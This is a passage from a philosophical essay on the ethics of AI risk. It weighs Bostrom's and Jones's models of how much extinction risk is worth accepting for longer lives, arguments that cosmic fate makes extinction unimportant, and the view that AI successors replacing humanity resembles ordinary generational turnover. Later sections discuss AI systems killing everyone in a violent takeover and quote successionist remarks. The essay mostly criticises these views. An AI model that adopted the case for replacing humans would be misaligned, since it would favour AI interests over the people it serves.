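Finally, Bostrom drops the assumption that safety improves at a steady pace. He expects a burst of progress once researchers have the finished system to study, and supposes that the risk falls at an annual rate of 70% for the first few months and 25% for the year after that, which would nearly halve it within 16 months. The best plan is then often to hurry through the years before the system is finished and pause for between a few months and a few years just before deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one case, where AGI would normally be five years away and the initial risk is 20%, the best plan is to build it at once, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. The advice to hurry depends on the burst of progress, and he offers no evidence for the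 size he assumes.

### Wealth and long life as prizes

Charles Jones reached a similar result. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) asks when a society should keep using an AI that speeds up economic growth but might kill everyone. According to a summary of a talk he gave on the work (Markus' Academy, 2023), the acceptable risk is one minus the ratio of people's welfare without AI to their welfare with it. This has the same form as Bostrom's 1 − 40/1400, but the benefit Jones first considers is greater wealth rather than longer life.

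The answer then depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value. In one version, AI raises growth to 10% a year, with a single chance of disaster at the start. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, society should accept a 33% risk. If extra consumption loses its value faster, as economists commonly assume, the figure drops to 2% or less. Houlden's (2024) summary for non-economists, *The AI Dilemma*, helps to explain why. A year of life is now worth about six times today's annual consumption, and no amount of wealth can raise that above seven times on one of these common assumptions, or six and a half on the other, so people who already live comfortably have little reason to risk their lives for more wealth.

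Longer life changes this, because people would be risking their lives to gain more life. Jones told Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR) that halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk "from 4 percent to 25 percent or even more" (*What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*). So the willingness to take large risks comes almost entirely from the hope of living longer. Society still has good reason to reduce a risk it would accept, just as a patient who would accept a 25% chance of dying in surgery has good reason to pay for a better surgeon. Jones's later work supports heavy spending on reducing the danger.

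Matthew Barnett, who argues for faster AI development, writes in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026) that a one-year delay would clearly be worthwhile if it cut the probability of extinction by ten percentage points, but that a ten-year delay for a single point would not. The first delay reduces the risk by ten points a year and the second by a tenth of a point a year. Under Bostrom's inequality, when the risk is moderate, a worthwhile delay must reduce it by around two points a year with his death rate and by well under one with the actual death rate, so Barnett's judgments hold with either rate.

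Counting deaths leads to much the same conclusion. Barnett says that nearly a billion people would die during a ten-year delay, but at the present rate the number would be about 620 million. Each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 82 million expected deaths, so the delay would have to reduce the risk by about 7.6 points to prevent as many expected deaths as it allowed. This assumes that AI would have prevented all 620 million deaths, starting on the first day of the decade. If it would have prevented fewer, a smaller reduction in risk would be enough.

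Real proposals for delay lie between Barnett's two examples, so their merit depends on how much safety a year of delay would add. Barnett expects it to add very little, because he thinks AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and that aircraft, lifts and anaesthetics became safe through widespread use rather than pauses. But a plane crash leaves most people alive to learn from it. Those who expect that a failure of superintelligence would leave no one to learn from it have reason to think that more of the learning has to happen beforehand. Barnett also argues separately that AI successors could carry on civilization if humans died out.

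### Whose wishes count

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to the question itself. He points out that Bostrom's earlier work made him a leading advocate of reducing existential risk for the sake of the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Bostrom's new analysis leaves those people out and defers the rest of the analysis to a later paper. Häggström thinks this lets Bostrom disown the reckless conclusion whenever someone challenges it, while policymakers may take it at face value.

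Bostrom had answered such complaints in the online discussion of the paper. He thinks the paper's moral view may be one part of a more complicated truth, and that it is useful to work out what each part implies before combining them. He does not claim that the view is correct or that he would endorse it all things considered. Jan Kulveit, a critic, predicted that people would quote the paper as though it supported acceleration, and Bostrom agreed that this was plausible.

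The method is reasonable, but its answer depends mostly on the perspective chosen. If we care about whether humanity survives rather than how long each living person does, we would replace the 2.5% death rate in the formula with the background extinction risk, which might be 0.1% a year. If superintelligence would remove that risk, and safety research made the same progress as before, it would be right to wait until the danger from superintelligence had fallen to about 1%. Starting from 20%, that would take 29 years instead of eight months.

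Even people who care only about those now alive may want more than a long life. Kulveit objects that they also want their children to be happy, the world to continue, and their surroundings to make sense to them, and a count of healthy years includes none of these. Bostrom replies that concern for family doesn't clearly favor or oppose delaying AI. Grandparents may want a delay for the sake of their grandchildren, but young people have parents and grandparents who don't have time to wait. He adds that AI might make the world easier to understand by explaining things better. He concedes that a wish for the world not to end needs a separate analysis, which he has not done.

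Even a modest concern for future generations can greatly lengthen the time people would wait before launching AI. A reader of Bostrom's paper reran his model assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, they would wait 11 years, instead of the eight months they would wait if purely selfish. The longer wait would reduce their remaining life expectancy from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch from nearly 19% to about 6%. A small sacrifice allows a much longer wait because life expectancy in the model is almost the same across a wide range of launch dates near the one that maximizes it.

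The models also don't account for whether everyone dies together. According to Markus' Academy, the planner in Jones's model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people. Bostrom's formula works the same way, and a reader pointed out that it would therefore also justify killing up to 97% of humanity for certain if the survivors could live for 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would find that monstrous, yet anyone who cares at all about later generations has a reason to prefer it to a 97% chance of extinction, because the survivors could have children. Bostrom answered that killing people at random may be morally different from allowing a technology to develop, and that such a lottery would produce extreme inequality between the winners and the dead. Both answers are sensible, but they rely on considerations that a sum of expected years leaves out.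 If we include those, it is hard to justify excluding people's other objections to gambling with everyone's lives.

Häggström complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He doubts that many people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He does not demand unanimity, which would amount to a ban, but thinks that a solid majority of the world's population should have to agree. In the online discussion, Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision about surgery, and that one can study what would be good for people without deciding who ought to choose. This is a fair defence of the calculation. But a patient who consents to an operation risks only their own life, whereas whoever launches a superintelligence risks the lives of eight billion people, including those who would refuse.

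### Who would get the extra years

The 97% figure assumes that everybody receives the new medicine. One critic asked what would happen if only about 3,000 billionaires received it. Their extra centuries would raise the world's average life expectancy by about four hours, so almost no risk would be worth taking. Less extreme cases are more troubling, because the average can rise a lot while most people gain nothing. If 1% of people had 1,400 years left to live and the rest had their usual 40, the average would be 53.6 years and the break-even risk about 25%. At that level of risk, 99% of people would face a 25% chance of death for the benefit of the other 1%, unless AI improved their lives in some other way.

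Bostrom gives more weight to the worse off by asking when each group would want the launch, but he treats the question of which people or countries would gain most as outside the paper's scope. Treatments might well become cheap, as vaccines have, and a superintelligence that obeyed a decent government could make them available to all. The calculation has to assume that treatments would become widely available in some such way. Another reader worried that a small group might use the AI to hold everyone else in permanent servitude. Some forms of servitude would be worse than death, so the simple model is wrong to count all bad outcomes as zero further years of life.

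### Taking the gamble more than once

A rule that is reasonable to follow once may be disastrous if followed repeatedly. Suppose a society refuses to slow down dangerous technologies unless each year of delay would reduce the risk of extinction by more than one percentage point. If it faces such a choice every year, it could run a 1% risk each time, and its chance of surviving a century would then be about 37% (0.99^100). A critic of Bostrom's paper similarly argues that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have risked everything on slim hopes of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

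The natural reply is that superintelligence is a one-time gamble. Earlier generations had no option that offered even the 3% chance of living for 1,400 years that the formula requires. And if this gamble succeeds, death rates will be too low to make haste worthwhile.

Whether that reply works depends on how people value additional years. If all years count equally, someone with 1,400 years ahead of them should accept a risk of death of up to 50% to double that to 2,800, and then do the same again. A person who always takes such offers is almost certain to die within a few rounds. With a 3% discount rate, someone who already expected 1,400 years should accept a risk of only about 2%, even for endless life. But the same discount rate lowers the highest acceptable risk for the first gamble from 97% to 44%, so Bostrom can't keep the 97% figure and also have a good reason for people to stop after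 one success.

The model's rule is to launch once the risk has fallen to a certain level, and waiting lowers the risk toward that level. One reader was therefore wrong to suspect that, under the model, it would always be better to wait a few more years because there will always be a living generation with decades ahead of it. Bostrom does see a similar political danger, though. If the people in charge are never very old or very sick, each group of leaders may have selfish reasons to leave the launch to the next.

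### Why the argument applies only to AI

The argument depends on AI being a way to greatly extend human life, and probably the only way available soon. Barnett defends the first claim by pointing out that an AI capable of wiping out humanity would also have to be capable of extraordinary medical advances. That is plausible as a claim about ability, but treatments also need trials, factories and hospitals. Barnett himself argues that better medical AI would not reverse ageing without a wider economy to support it. People would continue to die while that economy was being built.

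A reader complained that Bostrom examines many rates of safety progress but never estimates how likely researchers are to slow ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that progress against ageing would make a longer delay desirable, but says that it has been slow so far. In one of his cases with a 50% risk, the best pause once AGI is available is 1.3 years. If ordinary death rates had already fallen to the level he hopes for from AI, the best pause would be 6.3 years, or nearly 15 with a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3%. The argument for hurrying therefore depends on people facing death soon and on hurrying preventing it.

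Other threats to humanity, such as an asteroid or an engineered pandemic, would kill people without giving the survivors any extra years of life. The formula that gives 97% for superintelligence gives 1 − 40/40, or zero, for an asteroid. Bostrom counts protection against new bioweapons among the benefits that superintelligence could bring, so on his account such dangers are a reason to take precautions and perhaps to hurry with AI, not a risk that mortal people should accept.

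## The view that an indifferent universe makes the timing of extinction unimportant

A person can reject the gamble on superintelligence and still doubt that it matters much whether humanity ends soon. This doubt comes from the cosmic half of Lewis's reply, which concerns humanity as a whole rather than any one person's lifespan. *Our Cosmic Insignificance* (Kahane, 2013) quotes an 1898 letter in which the novelist Joseph Conrad wrote that the fate of a humanity that must perish in the end "is not worth troubling about".

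### When life will have to end

The Sun brightens as it ages and will make the Earth uninhabitable long before it burns out. Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, used a three-dimensional climate model to estimate how long plants could survive, since nearly all animals depend on them. The answer depends on how much warmth speeds up the reactions between rock and rainwater that remove carbon dioxide from the air. If the reactions speed up sharply, they will keep the temperature steady but starve plants of carbon dioxide in 1.35 to 1.84 billion years, depending on how little the hardiest plants can live on. If they barely speed up, heat will kill land plants instead, in 1.68 to 1.87 billion years. Estimates of when the Earth will lose its oceans range from 1.1 to 2.2 billion years. In about 5 billion years the Sun will swell into a red giant and probably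 engulf the planet. Scientists have revised such dates considerably since 1982, when one study estimated that plants would last only another 100 million years.

These dates assume that nobody intervenes to keep the Earth habitable. Haqq-Misra and Wolf mention that a future civilization might put up sunshades, move the Earth to a wider orbit or remove gas from the Sun. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (Harry 2026) proposes blocking out the ageing Sun entirely and lighting the Earth with lasers powered by fusion reactors floating in the giant planets. Those planets hold enough fuel to supply about 4.9 × 10^40 joules, and the Earth receives 5.4 × 10^24 joules of sunlight a year, so the fuel would last about 9 quadrillion years. The scheme is extremely speculative, and life on Earth would die within hours if the shade failed, but nothing in known physics limits the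 Earth's habitability to a billion years.

The fate of the universe sets a later limit on how long life can last. If the universe keeps expanding, it will grow colder until it reaches a state of maximum entropy, the "heat death", in which no usable energy remains. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) calls this the big freeze and cautions that the details depend on dark energy and dark matter, whose properties astronomers have not yet established. The last black holes would take roughly 10^100 years to evaporate, according to *Cosmology and Philosophy* (2025). *Principle of no paradoxical Universe* (2026) considers three possible fates in light of recent results from DESI, a survey that maps galaxies to measure how the universe expands. In two of them, the universe lasts forever but not in a state that could support life. In the third, it collapses about 21 billion years from now, when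 it is about 35 billion years old.

On any of these accounts, Lewis was right that the story will end. But our species is only about 300,000 years old, so another billion years would be more than 3,000 times as long as it has existed. Other dangers may end humanity well before the Sun does, but extinction within the next decade would come a hundred million times sooner than the Sun would cause it.

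### Lenman's argument

*On becoming extinct* (Lenman 2002) argues that the timing of extinction doesn't matter from an impersonal standpoint. Some generation has to be the last, and its members will suffer because much of what people work for needs successors to carry it on. Lenman compares their disappointment to that of people who had planned to have children and find that they can't. If extinction comes later, a later generation will suffer the same disappointment. Lenman therefore concludes that, seen impersonally, it makes "no very obvious difference" which generation bears this misfortune (quoted in Handfield, *A good exit*).

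The natural objection is that humanity would be dying young. Lenman replies that a species has no childhood or old age in the way a person does. The present will look like the childhood of the species if humans last for many thousands of years more, but alien observers would take it for old age if humans disappeared tomorrow. Only someone who believes history is heading towards a goal can say that humanity would have died before reaching it, and Lenman thinks few people now believe that.

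Handfield supports him by comparing two human populations. One is as large as New York's and dies out fairly soon, and the other is the size of the English town of Swindon and lasts far longer. Both histories contain the same number of lives, and each life in one has an equally good counterpart in the other. Handfield sees no reason to prefer the longer history, and it is hard to disagree. But a real extinction would reduce the number of lives, which the comparison holds fixed. If humanity ended this decade, the people of the next million years would never live, rather than living earlier and closer together. Spreading the same lives over a longer time may have no value even if having more lives is very valuable.

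The certainty of an eventual end therefore supports the argument less than it seems to. If further generations of people with good lives would make the world better, then a later end is better than an earlier one, just as Tolstoy's long life was better than Keats's short one although both men had to die. If further generations would add nothing of value, then neither would humanity lasting for ever, and the fate of the Sun is irrelevant. In both cases, whether the timing of extinction matters depends on the value of additional lives, which we can't learn from astronomy.

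If an evil must happen exactly once and is equally bad whenever it happens, its timing is unimportant. The misfortune of being the last generation comes close to this, but its severity can vary enormously. The last people might be eight billion who had expected to have grandchildren, or a few thousand who had long ago accepted the end. Even if extinction is inevitable, it could be peaceful, so a violent extinction now would involve mass killing that a later end might avoid.

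Handfield also points out that delaying extinction always benefits somebody. If humanity lasts one generation longer, the people who would have been last are better off, because others continue their work. The new last generation suffers the misfortune instead, but the delay has not made its members worse off, since they would otherwise never have existed. So even on a person-affecting view, delay does more than move the evil that Lenman describes to a later generation. The weakness of this reply is that it would favour delay even if the additional people had terrible lives. Handfield accepts that such lives can make the world worse, whether or not the people who live them are wronged.

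### Small, temporary and on our own

Lenman's argument is sober, but the idea that cosmic fate makes extinction unimportant owes much of its appeal to a mood. *A Free Man's Worship* (Russell 1903), the most famous expression of that mood, says that all human achievement must perish "in the vast death of the solar system", that matter is "blind to good and evil", and that we can build safely only on a foundation of "unyielding despair". Passages like this conflate three claims: that humanity is tiny, that it is temporary, and that nothing outside it cares what happens to it.

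Russell himself did not infer that what happens to people is unimportant. He urged his readers to comfort and encourage one another because they have very little time to do so. In 1929 he wrote that the essay relied on a more Platonic metaphysics than he now believed in.

Kahane argues that humanity's small size can't reduce its value. If pain is bad because of what it feels like, it is equally bad in a closet and in an enormous empty hall. He thinks size seems relevant because we confuse value with significance, by which he means how much attention something deserves given everything else that matters. A tragedy that fills several pages of a local newspaper may get a footnote in a history of the county and no mention in a history of England, because a wider view includes more things that deserve attention. But empty space and lifeless planets don't add to those things, because nothing that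 happens to them is good or bad in itself. If there is no life elsewhere, life on Earth is the only thing in the universe that matters, and humans, with their capacity for thought, love and morality, are probably the most significant part of it. Kahane concludes that this would give our efforts to avoid disaster "a cosmic urgency". If the universe is full of other civilizations, our survival would make much less difference to the whole.

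This argument answers the complaint about size well, but it is a less reliable guide to how much we should do to prevent extinction. Discovering a thousand other civilizations would make humanity a smaller part of everything that matters, but the deaths of eight billion people would be just as bad for those people. Whether we are alone affects how bad extinction would be only if there is some further value in the universe containing intelligent life at all, or if rarity itself adds value. Kahane thinks rarity does add value, as it does for the last surviving statue of its kind. Someone who is unconvinced by the comparison with statues can still accept that being small does not make extinction trivial.

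People who argue from the brevity of life often say that nothing we do now will matter in a million years. Nagel (1971) replies in *The Absurd* that, if this is true, nothing that will be true in a million years matters now either. That includes the fact that our actions will no longer matter then, so this fact gives us no reason to care less about them today. He also asks why a life that is absurd because it lasts only seventy years would be less absurd if it lasted forever.

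Nagel's reply is effective because it applies the critic's principle in both directions, but people who worry about extinction should be careful not to adopt that principle. If nothing that will be the case in a million years matters now, then it doesn't matter now whether anyone will be alive then, and they lose one of the main reasons for wanting humanity to last. The reply still preserves the importance of what happens to people today, since a treatment that relieves someone's pain is worth giving even though everyone will eventually forget it.

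Nagel's own explanation of why life can seem absurd is that we take our lives seriously, yet can always step back and see that our reasons for doing so rest on assumptions we can't justify without circular reasoning. Stepping back shows only that justification ends somewhere, not that our concerns are mistaken. If nothing matters from that detached position, Nagel says, then this fact doesn't matter either, and irony is a more fitting response than despair or the heroic defiance that the French writer Albert Camus recommended. People who view their lives with irony can still look after them, for example by seeing a doctor when they are ill.

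Thomas Wells, who blogs as philosophersbeard, relies most openly on the claim that nothing outside us cares. He writes that "from the perspective of the universe it won't matter" when humanity ends, and infers that it shouldn't matter to us now. This inference looks better than it is because "indifferent" has two meanings. *Why the indifference of the universe is irrelevant to life's meaning* explains that a person who is indifferent between two options has compared them and values them equally. The universe is indifferent only in the sense that it has no perspective. It has not compared human survival with extinction, so there is no judgement for us to agree with.

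Kahane, in *Is the Universe Indifferent?*, adds that the complaint makes sense only if human suffering matters, because there would be nothing chilling about a universe that ignored unimportant things. He also asks why it isn't enough that people care about one another. In his view, those who lament the universe's indifference want some force to prevent terrible things from happening, rather than more sympathy, but the laws of nature work without regard to good and evil. If that is what cosmic indifference means, it strengthens the practical case for preventing extinction, because people have to be more careful when nothing else will protect them.

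### What different theories of value imply

Someone might reply that all this assumes things can matter, and that an indifferent universe puts that assumption in doubt. Philosophers disagree about whether values exist independently of us, depend on creatures that value things, or don't exist.

If values exist independently, then the badness of a child's death doesn't depend on whether the universe cares, just as the truths of arithmetic don't. Kahane argues that the size of the universe has no bearing on whether such values exist. If science rules them out, it would rule them out in a universe of any size, even a tiny one.

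Elson (2025), in *The size of the universe against robust realism*, argues that the vastness of the universe weakens the case for robust realism, the theory that there are ethical properties distinct in kind from those science describes. As Daily Nous' *Does the Size of the Universe Matter to Whether Anything Objectively Matters?* summarizes his argument, one reason to believe the theory is that it explains our judgements about good and bad. But an explanation deserves more credit when it accounts for a larger part of the total evidence. In a vast universe, our judgements are a very small part of everything there is to explain, so they support robust realism less than they would in a small one.

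One reader objected that the evidence relevant to a question does not grow with the size of the universe. For example, fossils that support a theory about dinosaurs don't become weaker evidence when astronomers discover another galaxy. Elson answers that robust realism belongs to a theory of everything, so everything counts as evidence, but he acknowledges that this is a major point of disagreement and says he is very uncertain about the whole area. Even if he is right, we should only become less confident in one theory of what value is. That wouldn't give us a reason to think extinction is less bad, compared with anything else, than we thought before.

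If value depends on valuers, as some theories hold, it may seem that nothing could be bad once everyone has gone. Wells suggests this when he says that nobody would be left to care. Kahane distinguishes where values come from and what they apply to. We can judge that a prehistoric mammal's agonizing death was bad, although no human was alive to think so. People can likewise care now about what happens after they die, as parents do when they buy life insurance. The people who decide whether to prevent extinction are also alive and do care about things.

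These theories make the badness of being extinct depend on what people value. Iain, the blog reader who would struggle to weep for the loss of the species, is not necessarily mistaken if he would still feel that way after thinking it through. Kahane notes that even on these theories people can be wrong about what is valuable, so a first reaction may be mistaken. But almost everyone is disturbed by the prospect of billions of people being killed, and the theories give full weight to that concern.

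The remaining possibility is nihilism, the view that nothing is good or bad. If it is true, extinction isn't bad, but neither is torture, and spending all the world's income on preventing extinction wouldn't be a mistake. Nihilism therefore gives no reason to do less to prevent extinction. Kahane observes that it can't justify despair either, because if nothing matters, it doesn't matter that nothing matters.

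### Poverty and disease from the same distance

Most people who call extinction unimportant on a cosmic scale still think some problems matter, and want society to attend to poverty or disease instead. But a standpoint distant enough to make extinction look trivial makes these problems look trivial too. The 62 million or so deaths in an ordinary year are less than 1% of the eight billion that extinction would cause. If eight billion deaths are too few to matter among hundreds of billions of galaxies, then so are 62 million, and so is one child's death from malaria. People who judge extinction on a cosmic scale but malaria on a human scale are comparing them by different standards.

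Uncertainty about nihilism doesn't change how preventing extinction compares with other causes. Suppose the probability that anything matters is p. If something does matter, a sum of money would do an amount of good E if spent on preventing extinction and D if spent on fighting disease. If nihilism is true, neither use does any good, so the expected values are pE and pD. Lowering p reduces both by the same proportion, so their ratio is E/D whether p is 99% or 1%.

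Fighting disease might still deserve the money, because it is more certain to work or because the danger of extinction is very small. Both reasons need evidence about costs and probabilities, and the indifference of the universe doesn't provide any.

### How much concern Lenman leaves

Lenman can escape this objection, because he doesn't judge poverty and extinction from different perspectives. He keeps all our ordinary concerns, so poverty is bad because of what it does to the poor, and a catastrophe that kills everyone is bad because of what it does to its victims and to everything they were trying to achieve. He rejects only the further claim that, apart from all such concerns, it is better for humanity to end later. Someone who gives up that claim will think extinction less bad relative to poverty than before, but needn't treat anyone's suffering as trivial. To refute Lenman, a critic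 would have to show that additional lives or achievements make the world better even if nobody now alive cares about them, and the sheer length of a billion years doesn't show that.

What he leaves is substantial. All the early deaths still count in full, and so does the harm to people's projects. Handfield describes that harm with a simple model in which the wellbeing of generation i, when there are n generations altogether, is

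wᵢ(n) = pᵢ + sᵢ(n).

The term pᵢ stands for the goods a generation produces and enjoys by itself, such as pleasure and comfort, and sᵢ(n) stands for goods that depend on later generations, such as the survival of just institutions or the completion of scientific work. If generation i is the last, it loses whatever its successors would have contributed. Handfield thinks this is the most powerful kind of reason we have to prolong the species, and Samuel Scheffler has made a similar argument.

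Every generation that values its successors' work has this reason. Lenman may be right that no date for extinction is worse than another when we consider history from outside. But decisions about extinction are always made by a particular generation, and for almost any generation, extinction would be better later than now. On his view, people today have as much reason to prevent their own extinction as they would if the universe were going to last forever.

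The view does weaken the case for preventing extinction in the distant future. Handfield assumes that our projects need successors for a substantial but limited time. Someone who restores a cathedral may want it to stand for centuries, but is unlikely to care whether it stands in a million years. For people alive now, the difference between extinction in ten years and in a thousand is therefore very large, while the difference between a million years and a billion is slight. Lenman's view gives us little reason to start work on a sunshade for the ageing Sun. It also implies that nothing need be lost if people someday freely stop having children and are content to be the last. Neither conclusion gives us much reason to worry less about an AI that might kill everyone within a decade.

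The fate of the universe may eventually make the timing of extinction important in a different way, because humanity could last too long. Handfield expects that if humanity survives long enough, the dying of the stars will make conditions so grim that it would be better for no further generations to be born. The people alive then might still want successors to continue their work, and would have to choose between that wish and sparing their descendants wretched lives. The prospect of such a future is no reason to accept an early end. Handfield thinks that even after the worst effects of climate change or nuclear war, there would probably be some chance that humanity would outlast the hardship and that later generations would flourish.

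## The view that replacement by AI resembles the turnover of generations

Most of the arguments so far rest on the assumption that nothing takes humanity's place. Barnett rejects that assumption for AI. An asteroid large enough to kill everyone would leave a lifeless or barely habitable planet, but AI systems that killed everyone would presumably keep running. They could build a civilization and spread to other stars, as humans might have done. He calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". It would be an absolute disaster for the eight billion people alive, but in his view a short-term and local one, because intelligent life from Earth would still have a future.

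Barnett is responding to an argument from Bostrom's earlier work, that even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction is worth more than faster progress because so many people could live later. He cites Bostrom's figure of more than 10^23 future lives. Barnett says that this future is not lost if AI systems would live in humanity's place. He then weighs the remaining danger, to people now alive, against the lives that AI medicine might save, and derives his trade-offs between years of delay and percentage points of risk from that comparison.

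Defenders of this argument compare replacement by AI with the turnover of generations, which people already accept. Unless medicine improves greatly, everyone now alive will be dead in about 120 years, and people who don't yet exist will have replaced them. Today's plans and preferences will largely disappear with them. We don't think of this as the end of everything, because somebody carries on. If AI systems would carry on too, then minding replacement by them far more than replacement by our great-grandchildren looks like a bias in favour of our own species. Utilitarians in particular have held since Jeremy Bentham that a creature matters because it can suffer, not because of its species.

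Barnett uses the fact that everyone dies anyway differently from Decker. He thinks the deaths would matter enormously, and denies only that a further, astronomical loss would follow. He also doesn't want AI to replace humanity, unlike the people whom Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) calls "AI successionists".

### How far the comparison holds

Most people now alive can expect to die old. An AI that killed everyone within the next few years would take about forty years of life from each of them on average, years that the ordinary turnover of generations doesn't take. The AI successors would also have killed the people they replaced. Suppose one country exterminated the people of another and settled the land with an equal number of its own citizens, who went on to live good lives. The victims would have died within a century or so anyway, and other people would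 have taken their place, but nobody would liken the massacre to generational change. Barnett can accept this, because his claim is about what happens after the deaths, but then the comparison can't make the deaths themselves any less bad.

Generations also overlap. Fewer than 1% of people die in an ordinary year, so nearly everyone remains to teach newcomers how to speak, farm, and run a court. The philosopher Johann Frick imagines humans without this overlap, with each generation starting from scratch and knowing nothing of those before it. Frick thinks the species would survive but "a lot of what we mean by ‘humanity’" would be lost, in a passage the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns quotes in *‘Humanity’*. AI successors might do better than Frick's humans, since today's models learn from an enormous quantity of human writing. But AI systems could know all about human traditions without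 continuing any of them, just as a historian can know a great deal about Aztec religion without being an Aztec.

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, thinks of AI systems as more like children than like other inventions. He asks whether parents would want a button that turned off a child who did the wrong thing. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes him as saying "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA" when asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity. Few parents would want the button, but they rarely have reason to, because a child usually inherits something like their own capacity for sympathy, depends on them for well over a decade, and grows up among millions of other people who would try to prevent a murder. In many countries, people who murder their parents can't inherit from them, and the same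 rule would seem to apply to AI systems if they are our children.

AIs would also resemble our children least if they killed everyone, which is the case the argument needs to cover. Barnett observes that current models behave ethically in the vast majority of conversations, and he sees no evidence that they are being deceptive. If later systems absorb human values, they may well carry on much of what people care about, but then they are unlikely to kill everyone. An AI that did so would have failed to absorb the rule against killing, which is one of the most widely shared rules that humans teach. Its civilization could still have value. Human conquerors have wiped out whole peoples and had descendants who lived decent lives, and a reader of Barnett's post asks whether the dinosaurs would have objected to an extinction that may have made room for mammals and eventually for us. But a violent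 takeover should make us less optimistic about what the successors would do next.

The last difference is consent. No generation chooses to grow old, but most parents choose to have children, and having children does not normally kill anyone. A few companies could create AI successors against the wishes of nearly everyone else.

Some forms of replacement would resemble generational turnover much more closely. For example, over several centuries people might freely choose to have fewer and fewer children, live out their lives in comfort, and leave their affairs to AI systems they had come to know and trust. Nobody would die early, the two populations would overlap for a long time, and people would have agreed to it. The only remaining objection would be to the absence of humans itself. But Hubinger fears a different outcome.

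### Whether the successors would make up for the loss

Human extinction caused by AI might leave no successors. Toby Tremlett, in a comment on Barnett's post, notes that someone could misuse AI to make a biological weapon before AI systems could look after themselves. He thinks such a weapon is unlikely to kill everybody, but if it did, the power stations would fail and the machines would stop too. The result would be much like that of the asteroid. The replacement argument therefore applies only to AI that can maintain and reproduce itself without human help.

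Another reader, Charlie Guthmann, questions the contrast by suggesting that an asteroid might also lead to a replacement. If there are civilizations elsewhere, some of them might eventually occupy the parts of the universe that humans would have reached. Someone who thinks AI successors make up for the loss of humanity should then think that aliens might do so too, and should worry less about asteroids.

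The best-known objection is that the successors might have no experiences. Barnett quotes Bostrom's image of "a Disneyland without children", a world full of marvels with nobody to enjoy them. He replies that this assumes, without justification, that living tissue has some special quality that computers will lack, however sophisticated. Some people who make the objection do assume this, but others are only unsure whether AI successors would be conscious, and that is enough to support the objection for anyone who counts future lives. If there is a 90% chance that the successors would be conscious, and their future would then be exactly as good as ours, replacement would still mean an expected loss of 10^22 lives on the figure of 10^23 future lives. That is more than a trillion times the number of people now alive.

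Defenders of the comparison answer that AI lives could also turn out to be much better than human ones, in which case keeping humans in charge would be the serious mistake. They conclude that we should suspend judgement about the distant future and look at the effects on people now alive. That would be right if the two possibilities balanced exactly, but one mistake would be easier to correct than the other. People who discovered that AI minds were conscious and happy could still create as many as they liked, whereas an AI that felt nothing might never see a reason to bring humanity back. This favours waiting until we know more, provided that people would use the time to find out and would act on what they learned. Bostrom points out that waiting would still lead to deaths.

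A reader posting as Denkenberger made the more general objection that Barnett needs the two futures to be of almost exactly equal value, because even a minute difference would outweigh everything that happens to the present generation. With 10^23 lives at stake, a difference of one part in ten trillion amounts to ten billion lives. Barnett replied that this assumes that preventing an AI takeover now would secure human control for ever. If humans will lose control sooner or later, prevention would only delay this, and very briefly by astronomical standards.

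This is the argument Lewis's readers heard about death and the Sun, that the end was coming anyway, now applied to human control. Denkenberger answered that the argument works only if the eventual loss of control is practically certain, and that even a probability of 99.9999999% would leave astronomical stakes. His arithmetic is correct. If an AI future were half as good as a human one, a one-in-a-billion chance of keeping control permanently would be worth 5 × 10^13 lives, about 6,000 times the present population. Many people reasonably distrust conclusions that depend on such tiny probabilities, and Barnett doubts that anyone can predict the effects of a policy over billions of years.

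One reply to Barnett doesn't need such numbers. Even if AI will inevitably take over, the timing could still matter, because a later takeover might be by a different AI. With another fifty years, people might learn how to build successors that have better lives and better aims, or that would take over without killing anybody. Barnett would want evidence that delay leads to a lasting improvement of this kind, and there is little so far.

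AI systems might also be conscious without having lives we would recognize as good. Dylan Richardson, commenting on the same post, thinks Barnett is far too confident that AI minds would be roughly like ours. Their experience might come in episodes that end whenever a task does, or in bursts of agony that only human approval relieves. There might be many minds or a single enormous one. Richardson gives a 50% chance that they would have only episodic mental states, though he calls this a random guess. If their lives were bad enough, replacement would be worse than leaving the universe empty.

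Defenders of this view usually argue that AI systems won't have random minds, because they learn from human data and companies want them to act like capable people. This is a good reason to expect AI systems to behave usefully while they have human customers. It is much weaker evidence about whether they have experiences, what those experiences are like, or what they would do after humans died out.

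### Whether it is a bias to prefer human successors

Many people would rather have human descendants even if the AI successors were happy, curious and kind. One objection is that they value an abstract category above the individuals who belong to it, as an extreme nationalist values the nation above its residents. In one thought experiment, people choose between two futures. In the first, everyone alive has a hundred years in utopia and then dies painlessly, after which conscious aliens settle the Earth. In the second, everyone has two hellish years and dies in pain, after which a new population of humans appears. Most people would probably choose the first, so the survival of the species can't be what they care about most.

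That seems right, but it shows only that people care more about a century of happiness than about who comes next. A fairer test would give the present generation the same hundred years in both cases and vary only the successors. Someone who then preferred humans needn't think the aliens worthless, just as a couple who would rather have a baby than build a robot needn't think the robot worthless.

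Finneron-Burns takes a similar distinction from the philosopher Bernard Williams. From a cosmic point of view, it may not matter which creatures have art and science, but it can still matter to us that humans do, because we feel a kinship with our own kind. That kinship would not excuse mistreating existing AI minds, but it can be a good reason for not wanting them to replace us. Strict utilitarians can't use this reason, because they give kinship no weight of its own. The charge of bias is therefore strongest against people who say they want only as much happiness as possible, whoever has it, but who treat an AI future as worthless without explaining why.

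### When replacement counts as extinction

People who agree that human extinction must never happen may disagree about what counts as extinction. Bostrom has defined humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth. Ord applies the word to humans but would extend it to any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to. On either definition, humanity could survive the death of every human if AI that fit the definition remained.

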